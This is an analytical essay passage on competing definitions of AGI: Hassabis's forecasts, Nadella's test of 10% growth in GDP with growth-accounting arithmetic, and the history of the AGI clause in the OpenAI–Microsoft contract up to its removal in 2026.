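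The new proofs are therefore better evidence of creativity than a high exam score, but how much better depends on whether they contain new ideas. If a model introduced an idea that mathematicians then use elsewhere, it did some of what Hassabis asks for, but if it combined known methods over thousands of pages, it showed great skill at a task someone else had set. Neither would show that it could choose a question as fruitful as Riemann's.

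### A shorter forecast

Hassabis has moved his forecast for AGI much closer during 2026.

| Date | Forecast | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
| January | Five to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| May | Four years, or sooner | 2030 or earlier |
| October | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 |

The May forecast comes from Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), and the October one from a *Wall Street Journal* profile that Kanchwala describes. Hassabis told the newspaper, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The profile gives his earlier forecast for 2026 as three to five years, which doesn't match what he told Kantrowitz in January. Kanchwala notes that accounts of his earlier forecasts differ.

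In nine months, the earliest date in his forecast has become about three years earlier, and the latest about seven years earlier. He may be more impressed by recent progress. In May he told Axios that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical approach. He may also have changed what he is predicting. In January he wanted AGI to include physical intelligence and said that robotics was still far behind. Kanchwala's account of his October definition mentions only cognition, and AGI that doesn't require physical intelligence should arrive sooner.

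The new forecast is also hard to reconcile with two others. In *Dædalus*, Hassabis expected human experts to supply the conjectures and hypotheses for "the next decade or so", with AI as their tool, but an AGI that met his definition in 2029 could supply its own. He also now expects AGI at about the time by which Legg gives only even odds of minimal AGI, which is a lower standard if Hassabis still means a system that could do what Einstein did.

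## Nadella's test: faster growth of the world economy

Satya Nadella prefers to judge AI by its effect on the economy, whereas Hassabis and Legg judge it by what it can do. He set out the idea in a February 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella*. Patel asked what Microsoft would do with so much AI if its yearly AI revenue rose from $13 billion to $130 billion. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. If AI was going to be like the Industrial Revolution, he wanted to see that kind of growth.

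Nadella dismissed AI companies' own claims to have reached an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His alternative test was the world economy "growing at 10%".

Nadella's test measures economic growth rather than any ability a system must have, so it doesn't define AGI. Later in the interview, Patel asked whether a system would ever automate everything people can do on a computer. Nadella said he had a problem with such definitions because "cognitive labor is not a static thing". If an AI agent sorts his email, he can spend his time reviewing the drafts it flags as important. If AI can do that too, he expects a third task to appear.

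### Which economy, and which 10%?

Nadella gave Patel more than one threshold. Just before he spoke of the world growing at 10%, he described the growth he wanted as "10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%". He may have meant that rich countries should grow by 7% or 10% before inflation and 5% after it, or he may have been correcting himself as he spoke.

In the transcript, the 10% fairly clearly refers to growth of the world economy. Patel took it that way and worked out that a $100 trillion world economy would gain $10 trillion a year. Nadella did not object, and later joked that Microsoft would be fine because the world was going to grow at 10%.

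It is unclear from the transcript whether the 10% is adjusted for inflation. Nadella explicitly adjusted only the 5% figure for developed countries. He also said those countries were growing at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the usual 2% figure is already adjusted for inflation.

A month later, Nadella changed the region to the developed world. In Madrona's *Inside Microsoft’s AI Bet* (2025), a conversation at the venture capital firm's annual meeting, he said that his formula for when AGI has arrived was "when, say, the developed world is growing at 10%". This time he connected growth with AGI, but he still didn't describe what the AI would be able to do.

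The test is demanding only if growth is adjusted for inflation. World output in current dollars rose by more than 10% in 2021, when economies reopened after the first year of the pandemic and prices rose, but nobody took that as a sign of AGI.

### The arithmetic

In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that year's world output at about $117 trillion. Developed countries produce roughly 60% of it at market exchange rates. The table applies Nadella's thresholds to that total and assumes the other countries grow at 4%, close to their recent rate.

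| Case, after inflation | World growth | Output added in the first year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 3% | $3.5 trillion | 23 years |
| Developed countries grow at 5% | 4.6% | $5.4 trillion | 15 years |
| Developed countries grow at 10% | 7.6% | $8.9 trillion | 9 years |
| The whole world grows at 10% | 10% | $11.7 trillion | 7 years |

These tests are very different. If developed countries grew at only 5%, the rest of the world would have to grow at 17.5% to bring world growth to 10%. The differences also compound, so after 25 years an economy growing at 3% is about twice its original size, while one growing at 10% is almost 11 times as large.

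Nadella told Madrona's audience that growth may have peaked at 10% during the Industrial Revolution, but actual growth was much slower. Britain's economy grew about 2% to 2.5% a year for much of the nineteenth century. The world economy's best long period was from 1950 to 1973, when it grew about 5% a year. China averaged around 10% for three decades after 1980, but it could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, which the world as a whole can't do.

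Nadella has not specified how long the growth must last, either. A single year of 10% growth could be a rebound from a deep recession, so a sensible version of the test would require several such years in a row.

Nadella's stated reason for demanding growth was that AI companies had to earn a return on their investment. In his example, a company that spends $100 billion on data centres and other equipment needs to earn about $100 billion a year from it. Its customers will pay that much only if they gain several times as much themselves, which he thought could not happen without broad economic growth.

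His example supports a much lower threshold than 10%. If customers gain three times what they pay, the $100 billion in sales creates $300 billion of value, about 0.25% of world output. If companies spent the $800 billion that Patel suggested to Nadella, the same reasoning would require a gain of only 2%, and that gain would not have to recur every year.

### What he has said since

When Patel interviewed him again in November 2025, Nadella said that the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to produce economic growth, because people had to change how they worked as well as buy machines. He thought AI might shorten this to 20 or 25 years.

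At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Nadella said he expected AI to bring growth around the world and "not just economic growth driven by capital expenses", according to Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). He admitted that developed countries were then mostly seeing growth from capital spending. He also predicted that a country's growth would depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) it could produce per dollar and per watt of power.

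Nadella repeated the condition in July, without the 10% figure, when CNN asked him whether AI was a bubble. He said productivity had to become broad GDP growth, or "we're not going to have this movie end well" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*).

By November he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces a report from The Verge in which he applies the phrase to how AGI might reorganise the economy. He worried that one AI model might take over the work of every kind of company, and said that a system with only capital and no labour was "not an economy". Such a system could still pass the 10% test, since output could grow very quickly while most people earned nothing from it.

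Nadella's latest essay returns to the use of AI. He argues that AI is already capable enough for much office work, and that companies should consider how much intelligence a task is worth before choosing a model (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*). If he is right, better models alone won't produce the growth he wants.

### How an economy could grow at 10%

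Economists use growth accounting to divide growth into contributions from labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and total factor productivity (TFP), which covers everything that lets an economy produce more from the same labour and capital. The basic formula is:

growth in output = labour's share × growth in labour + capital's share × growth in capital + growth in TFP

Labour receives about 60% of income in a typical rich country and capital about 40%. The table uses those shares and illustrative growth rates.

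| Case | Labour growth | Capital growth | TFP growth | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Fast TFP growth, ordinary investment | 0.5% | 3% | 8.5% | 10% |
| Fast TFP growth, fast investment | 0.5% | 10% | 5.7% | 10% |

Investment alone can't do it. Even when capital grows at 10% a year, TFP has to grow nearly six times as fast as usual.

Building that much capital is expensive too. Suppose a country's capital is worth three times its annual output, and 5% of it wears out each year. To grow at 2.5%, the country has to invest 22.5% of its output; to grow at 10%, it needs to invest 45%. China invested more than 40% during its boom, so this is possible, but it leaves a smaller share of output for households to consume. AI equipment increases the investment needed because it wears out or becomes obsolete faster than most buildings. In the second interview,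 Patel put the life of data centre hardware at five or six years.

AI could raise total factor productivity (TFP) by letting people finish work faster, but the work it doesn't speed up limits the gain. Suppose every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, AI makes some of them ten times faster, and workers move to whatever work remains. The table shows how much more the same people could produce, and the annual growth this would add if the change took ten years.

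| Share of working time that AI speeds up | Output if AI is ten times faster | Growth added each year | Output if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 2.0% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 6.2% | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 13.6% | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 21.3% | 20 times |

At 10% a year, output reaches 2.6 times its original level after a decade. Without any other improvement, AI would have to take over at least 61% of working time to achieve that, even if it did the work instantly. Growth would then slow again unless AI took over more.

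The economist William Baumol described a related problem in the 1960s. A string quartet needs the same four players and half an hour to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, but their wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, or the players will find other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. People spend a growing share of their money on things that technology has not made cheaper, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards the pace of its slow-growing parts.

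This "cost disease" is why some AI enthusiasts expect only moderate growth. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who advises the Federal Reserve, has discussed it, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'Both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed'*. Andreessen thought his view could be taken as good news, since it also meant that AI would not destroy all the jobs. But the argument depends on some important work staying slow. If robots can eventually care for patients and build houses, the slow part of the economy becomes much smaller.

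### Small gains or an explosion

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a well-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started with research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of US work, weighted by wages, and that companies could profitably automate about 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. From experiments with early AI tools, he estimated that AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity (TFP) in total over the decade. He thought the true figure might be below 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

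Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.66% rise in TFP over ten years is less than 0.07% a year. The fast-investment case above requires TFP growth to be 4.7 percentage points a year higher than usual, about 70 times as much.

His inputs have dated more than his method, because they come from studies of the AI of 2023 and earlier, long before an agent could complete 41% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. If AI instead took over half of all work and halved its cost, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year. That would roughly double the growth rate of a rich country, but it is still far from 10%. The multiplication is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the changes get bigger.

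In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI that could replace human labour across the economy might make growth about ten times faster than it is now. That would be well above Nadella's threshold.

Their main argument is that the supply of workers limits growth. Today a richer country can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more adults to work in them, so each new machine adds less than the last. If AI can do the work, the country can use its extra output to build more chips and robots, which produce more output. Some of the AI workers can also do research, which raises total factor productivity and speeds up growth further.

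The strength of this cycle depends on how much each machine produces. If machines did all the work, output would grow as fast as the stock of machines. A country that invested 25% of its output, had capital worth three times its output and lost 5% of that capital each year would grow at only 3.3%. If machines were productive enough that capital was worth one and a half times output, the same investment rate would produce 11.7% growth. Full automation would therefore bring 10% growth only if the machines were also cheap compared with what they produce.

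Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea of explosive growth, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that such growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was not justified.

Acemoglu mostly considers less capable AI than Erdil and Besiroglu do. He estimated the effects of companies using AI for a small share of tasks over a decade, while they considered the effects of AI that can replace people almost everywhere. The main open questions between them are how soon AI will move from the first situation to the second, and whether factories, power stations and laws can change as quickly as software.

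### AGI without growth

An AI system could meet OpenAI's charter definition, or Hassabis's much stricter one, years before the economy grew at 10%, because adoption takes time. Suppose an AGI would multiply output by 2.6 once everyone had adopted it. If adoption took ten years, the AGI would add 10 percentage points to annual growth. If adoption took 20 to 25 years, as Nadella expects, the AGI would add between 3.9 and 4.9 points. Over 70 years, it would add 1.4 points. Even with ordinary growth of 2.5% on top, only the ten-year case would reach the 10% in Nadella's test.

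Companies adopt technology slowly because they have to reorganise around it. As an example, Nadella described to Patel how companies the size of Microsoft made forecasts before email and spreadsheets. Staff faxed figures, someone collected them in a memo, and the forecast might arrive just in time for the next quarter. The spreadsheet saved a lot of time only once companies dropped the faxes and memos and let everyone edit the same file. At Davos he said big companies would find such changes harder than new companies would, because new companies can design their work around AI from the start.

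The law could delay adoption even longer. Nadella thought nobody could deploy very powerful AI today unless a person accepted liability for it, because "no society is going to allow for some human to say, 'AI did that.'" A hospital might own an AI surgeon better than any human but still need a doctor in the room to use it, so it would save little labour.

GDP also leaves out some of AI's benefits. Suppose a patient who used to pay $100 for medical advice now gets better advice from a free AI model. The patient is better off, but recorded spending on advice falls by $100. Statisticians can correct for this if they treat the free advice as the same product at a lower price, but they often have no good way to compare it with the paid advice. GDP also excludes most unpaid work, so an AI that helped millions of parents teach their children to read would add little to it at first.

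### Growth without AGI

An economy can also grow fast when AI contributes little or nothing. In the third quarter of 2020, the US economy grew at an annual rate of more than 30% because businesses were reopening after the first lockdowns.

Growth from an AI building boom is harder to interpret because it comes from spending on AI, not yet from anything AI has done. Construction counts towards GDP even if nobody ever uses the building. Suppose a country with an output of $1 trillion spends an extra $50 billion on data centres this year and produces all the equipment itself. Its economy grows by 5%. If it spends the same amount next year, the spending adds nothing to growth, and if it then stops, the economy shrinks by almost 5%. If $30 billion of the initial $50 billion goes on imported chips, only the other $20 billion counts towards the country's GDP.

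Nadella probably meant this when he called growth from capital spending a "narrow point in time calculation" at Davos. Angelo (2026) also reported that he warned about growth that comes solely from investment. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that a sign of a bubble would be if only technology companies were benefiting.

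These causes are hard to separate in the US figures for 2026. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the revised government estimate reported in Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The government raised its estimate partly because of business investment connected with the AI building boom and partly because of consumer spending.

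The 4.3% is an annual rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% over the three months. Some of that growth may have been a recovery from the spring. PBS News' *Breaking down the GDP report as U.S. economy slows in 2nd quarter* (2026) describes a slowdown that the war in Iran may have contributed to. If the war delayed some spending from spring to summer, it would have lowered growth in the second quarter and raised it in the third, even if AI had no effect.

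Productivity is a better indicator of the effects of using AI, because it measures how much people produce in an hour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Because productivity had not accelerated as well, the 4.3% is weak evidence that AI was transforming work.

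The two figures are not directly comparable because one annualises a single quarter and the other covers a full year. AI may still have contributed to the 2.1% growth, since productivity might have grown by only 1.5% without it. To measure AI's effect, economists would have to estimate growth without it, for example by comparing similar companies that adopted AI at different times, but Nadella's test includes no such comparison.

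This problem would matter less if the whole world grew at 10% for ten years. No recovery or building boom could plausibly last that long worldwide, so some new technology would almost certainly be responsible. That technology might still not be AGI, because thousands of narrow systems, each running one kind of factory, farm or laboratory, could also transform the economy.

### The case for judging AI by its effects

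Even with these faults, growth has advantages over the tests that AI companies use. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, but training one to raise GDP is much harder. Nadella complained to Madrona's audience that models had already reached the top of the existing scales. Government statisticians calculate GDP growth, so an AI company can't declare its own success.

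Growth also reflects human work that benchmarks leave out. For example, the time an accountant spends checking tax returns prepared by an AI reduces the AI's contribution to productivity. GDP still works as a measure when people move into new jobs, because it includes what customers pay for the new work.

These are good reasons to judge AI's usefulness by its economic effects, but weaker reasons to judge its generality that way, since electricity is extremely useful and has no intelligence.

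The usefulness argument also doesn't support a threshold as high as 10%, Nadella's strictest figure. If AI raised growth in developed countries from 2% to 4%, it would miss that threshold, yet it would add about $1.4 trillion to their output in the first year, and their economies would double in 18 years instead of 35.

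## AGI as a term in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

From July 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI included a condition that Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell whether that had happened. The contract never depended on economic growth, the measure of AI that Nadella prefers. The companies revised the terms several times, and some details of the 2023 version come only from press reports.

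| Terms | Meaning of AGI | Who decided | What a declaration triggered | Who gained from the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Almost the charter's wording | OpenAI's board | Microsoft had no licence to the AGI | OpenAI from an early one, Microsoft from a late one |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits | OpenAI's board, reportedly with Microsoft's agreement on the profit threshold | Microsoft lost access to later technology | The same, but the threshold protected Microsoft from a very early one |
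| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI, then an independent panel | Microsoft lost exclusivity, its revenue share and access to research methods | The same, with less at stake |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | None needed | Nobody | Nothing | Neither company |

### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said it would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission.

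The licence stopped at AGI because of that mission. A non-profit controlled OpenAI and wanted AGI to benefit all of humanity, which would be difficult if one corporation held the commercial rights to it. OpenAI also capped its investors' profits, at 100 times the original stake for the earliest ones. Microsoft could earn a great deal from earlier technology but would have no claim on AGI itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a 2023 joke by the financial columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, writes its investors a check for their capped return, tells them "bye" and goes back to working for humanity.

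The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The singular "system" excludes a collection of narrow programs, which the plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter could include, but the contract's definition still doesn't specify what "most" means.

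Brockman described a far more demanding standard for AGI when he announced the deal. He wrote that an AGI would master a field "to the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that did most paid work better than people but was mediocre at physics and composing would have met the contract's definition but not Brockman's.

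In a description of its structure quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI wrote that its board, on which Microsoft had no seat, "determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system fell outside Microsoft's licences "and other commercial terms". Declaring AGI early would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology for itself. Waiting would have given Microsoft more years of access, but OpenAI had a reason to wait because it still needed Microsoft's money and computers.

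Microsoft accepted these terms because hardly anyone there expected AGI soon. Its executives had few reservations about the provision, The Information reports, and people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Court documents that GeekWire examined support this. In 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, noted in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more selling cloud computing than from its capped return.

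In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and was building products on OpenAI's models. Nadella got a warning call 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Altman was back within days, but the episode showed how little notice Microsoft might get of a decision to declare AGI.

### The $100 billion threshold

The companies had already changed the terms earlier that year. In December 2024 The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" all the profits that Microsoft and the other earliest investors could ever claim, about $100 billion. WIRED reported in 2025 that the contract called this "sufficient AGI" and required Microsoft to agree that OpenAI had reached it.

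Reports differ on how the profit threshold affected the board's power to declare AGI. The Information's use of "only" suggests that the board could not do so on scientific grounds alone. But *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) describes two separate triggers, either of which could deny Microsoft access to later models: a declaration by the board, or technology that reached the profit threshold. WIRED's account is closer to Ticong's. If the triggers were separate, the profit threshold did not protect Microsoft from a board declaration based on the charter's definition.

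The $100 billion threshold for AGI was based on the cap on investors' profits. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board put the company's target return at $92 billion, about seven times its $13 billion investment, according to California Insider. The target would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025, more than doubling in four years. If the threshold rose with it, OpenAI would eventually have needed a system capable of generating more than $200 billion in profits.

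### Profit and intelligence

Profit is a weak measure of intelligence because it also depends on prices, costs and rivals. Suppose a company rents out 2.5 million AI workers for $50,000 a year each and spends $10,000 a year running each one. Its profit in the first year is $100 billion. Then a rival releases an equally good system, and competition pushes the price down to $11,000. The company's profit falls to $2.5 billion a year, so it would now need 40 years to earn $100 billion, although its AI is as capable as before.

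A company can also make $100 billion in profit without general intelligence, as Saudi Aramco did in 2022 by selling oil. The threshold was reportedly a cumulative total with no deadline, so a mediocre chatbot that made $4 billion a year in profit would reach it in 25 years. A charity that built a highly capable AI system and gave it away would make no profit and so would not reach the threshold.

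*OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a 2026 commentary in The Daily Star, criticises the AGI provision as neither concrete nor easy to observe. It asks how anyone could measure AI's ability to do most work if legal or ethical concerns kept the AI out of use. A profit threshold would be easier for a judge to apply than the charter's definition, which raises that problem and many others, because the judge could begin with the accounts.

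Business contracts often contain similar terms. For example, when one company buys another, the seller may receive an extra payment, called an earn-out, if the business reaches a profit target. People don't treat that target as a measure of the employees' intelligence.

The threshold also suited this deal because Microsoft needed protection against losing access to OpenAI's technology before its investment paid off. Requiring a system that could generate all the profit the investors would ever receive would provide that protection, however intelligent the system was.

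The word "ability" is hard to apply because it requires a forecast, whereas accountants can audit profits a company has already made. OpenAI might calculate that a new model could earn $100 billion over eight years, while Microsoft might expect competitors to undercut it after two. A judge would find this dispute difficult, but courts make similar forecasts when they award damages for lost profits. They would have almost no precedent for deciding whether a model outperforms humans at most work.

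### An independent panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to replace its capped-profit business with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the change needed Microsoft's approval, according to GeekWire. Microsoft wanted to keep its access to OpenAI's models after AGI.

On 28 October OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft backed the restructuring and held about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration.

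Verification of AGI would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20%. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, mainly those for making new models. That access would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to model architecture, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and adjusting models, because the companies did not count these as research.

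The announcement does not give the definition that the panel would use. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that both the definition and the way the panel would work were unclear. *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse* raises the question of who would choose the experts. The answers could have determined the panel's decision. Specialists in AI and labour economics would be suited to judging whether the charter's definition had been met, while a profit threshold would require accountants to assess it.

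The restructuring also removed the basis for the old profit threshold. The $100 billion was the most that early investors could receive, but ordinary shareholders have no such cap. The companies could have kept the $100 billion figure, but it would no longer have marked the point at which Microsoft had received everything it was due.

The announcement is also vague about timing. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last "until" AGI, while its revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI. A limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology would apply only before a declaration. If the panel had taken a year to decide, the companies might have disagreed about who could sell what during that year. The full contract may be more precise.

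The Decoder observed that both chief executives had publicly dismissed the term on which these payments depended. OpenAI also planned an automated researcher for March 2028, and Altman and Pachocki said they would "define what that means" when the time came. OpenAI could define that research target itself, but it now had to persuade the panel of any claim to have reached AGI.

### A declaration in 2025 and in 2026

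The table compares what Microsoft would have had after an AGI declaration in two hypothetical cases. In the first, OpenAI's board declares AGI in July 2025, relying on the charter's definition. In the second, OpenAI declares it in January 2026 and the panel agrees at once. The July column is based on Ticong's account of the old terms and OpenAI's description of its structure.

| Microsoft's rights | After a declaration in July 2025 | After a verified declaration in January 2026 |
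|---|---|---|
| Models it already used | Kept | Kept through 2032 |
| Later, more capable models | Lost | Kept through 2032, with safety guardrails |
| Confidential research methods | No right to those behind the AGI | Lost nearly five years early |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | None over the AGI | Lost |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | None from the AGI | Ended |
| Building AGI of its own | Not with OpenAI's research | Allowed, with no limit on computing power |

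In July 2025, Microsoft's main risk was losing access to OpenAI's later models. It could have kept selling products based on the models it already had, but those would have quickly become outdated as competitors released better ones. Microsoft also could not have used OpenAI's research to build a replacement.

Microsoft would probably have fought such a declaration. OpenAI was losing money in 2025, so Microsoft could have argued that none of OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. If The Information's account is right, that argument might have defeated the declaration. If Ticong's is right, Microsoft would have had to argue that the AI did not outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That would not have been hard, because even the best agents at the time could complete few of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

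By January 2026, the main effect of declaring AGI would have been financial. If OpenAI's revenue were, for example, $30 billion a year, a 20% share would bring Microsoft $6 billion a year until the panel verified AGI. But Microsoft also owned 27% of OpenAI, so an extra $6 billion for OpenAI would be worth about $1.6 billion to Microsoft as a shareholder. Microsoft's net loss would be about $4.4 billion a year, which is substantial but not a threat to its whole AI business.

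Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity in January as well, so OpenAI could have sold its models through Amazon and Google. The terms announced in October were harsher for Microsoft in one respect, because they would end the revenue share altogether. The old terms excluded only the AGI from the commercial agreement and still covered earlier technology. OpenAI might not have stopped paying at once, because the companies had also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period.

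### From an unchanged definition to none

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a new round of investment that included Amazon. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their own agreement had not changed, including its definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it. The companies had not published the definition in October, so outsiders could not learn what it was from the statement.

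According to the statement, Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, was still the only cloud that could host OpenAI's "stateless" APIs. An API lets other companies' software use a model, and a stateless one keeps no memory of earlier requests. Even if OpenAI developed such a product with Amazon, the requests would have to run on Azure. A verified declaration of AGI would have released OpenAI from this restriction.

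OpenAI negotiated its way out instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the talks began because OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared might break the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the changes themselves.

OpenAI (2026) announced the amended agreement on 27 April. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models, which had been 20% according to The Decoder.

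The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from its words about "technology progress" that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, concluded the same. Their reading makes sense because the licence and the revenue share now both have fixed end dates. The announcement also does not mention the research methods, which Microsoft had been due to lose once AGI was reached or after 2030, but Brockman has since said that AGI no longer triggers a contract.

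The agreement gave each company part of what it would have gained if AGI had been declared when it suited that company. OpenAI was freed from exclusivity, as it would have been after an early declaration. Microsoft can count on revenue through 2030, as it could have if AGI had not been declared before then, though a cap limits the total. The agreement also ended the risk of a long dispute over what "AGI" meant.

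Microsoft had other reasons to give up exclusivity. Foley notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google, so the amendment partly approved what was already happening. Wes Miller, an analyst at her firm, thought neither Microsoft nor OpenAI still had a clear lead. Hood's prediction about cloud computing was also coming true. OpenAI's commitments made up 45%, or about $280 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, more than twice what Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth in October.

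### Musk's claim about GPT-4

In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court, seeking, among other things, a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early but incomplete version of an AGI system. Musk also argued that OpenAI's new board had reason to delay any declaration of AGI because the delay would benefit Microsoft.

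His argument about the board was stronger than his claim about the model. The board that reinstated Altman had good reason to avoid a fight with OpenAI's largest investor, and outsiders could overrule its judgment only by going to court. But GPT-4 needed frequent human direction and made many mistakes, so it was neither highly autonomous nor better than people at most work. It also fell far short of the definition Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed.

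Musk withdrew the suit that June. He filed a new one in federal court in August 2024, as AI Law Wiki records, and dropped more of his claims before the trial in spring 2026. The remaining claims centred on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust when they built a for-profit business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reports, and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

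The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI in May, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about and supported the plans for a for-profit subsidiary and had sued too late. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI. The answer would no longer have affected Microsoft's licence, because OpenAI and Microsoft had amended their agreement three weeks earlier.

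### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon may also have tied part of an investment in OpenAI to AGI in 2026, though this has not been confirmed. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that, under terms still being negotiated, Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI either reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

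Amazon and OpenAI announced the investment two days later. EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI* (2026) confirms that it is split into $15 billion and $35 billion, with a deadline of 31 December 2028 for meeting the conditions on the larger part. According to Mentat, a little-known website, Amazon's regulatory filing lists two triggers, an application by OpenAI to go public and a "milestone" whose definition is blacked out. The milestone could be AGI, but it could as easily be a revenue target.

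Mentat also quotes a denial from Altman: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Taken literally, this rules out terms like Microsoft's, whose rights would have ended at AGI, but not the reported condition that would have triggered Amazon's second payment. OpenAI would have gained from declaring AGI early in both cases, but in Amazon's case it would have received $35 billion in new money.

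Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by 31 July 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. The payment is not evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI, because steps towards a stock listing could have triggered it, or Amazon could have chosen to pay early.

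## The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the AGI clause ended. The company's leaders could therefore talk about having reached AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights, and they did so in very different tones.

Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" as the guest on the first episode of the Sources podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The episode was due out on 1 September, according to Sources' *Trailer*.

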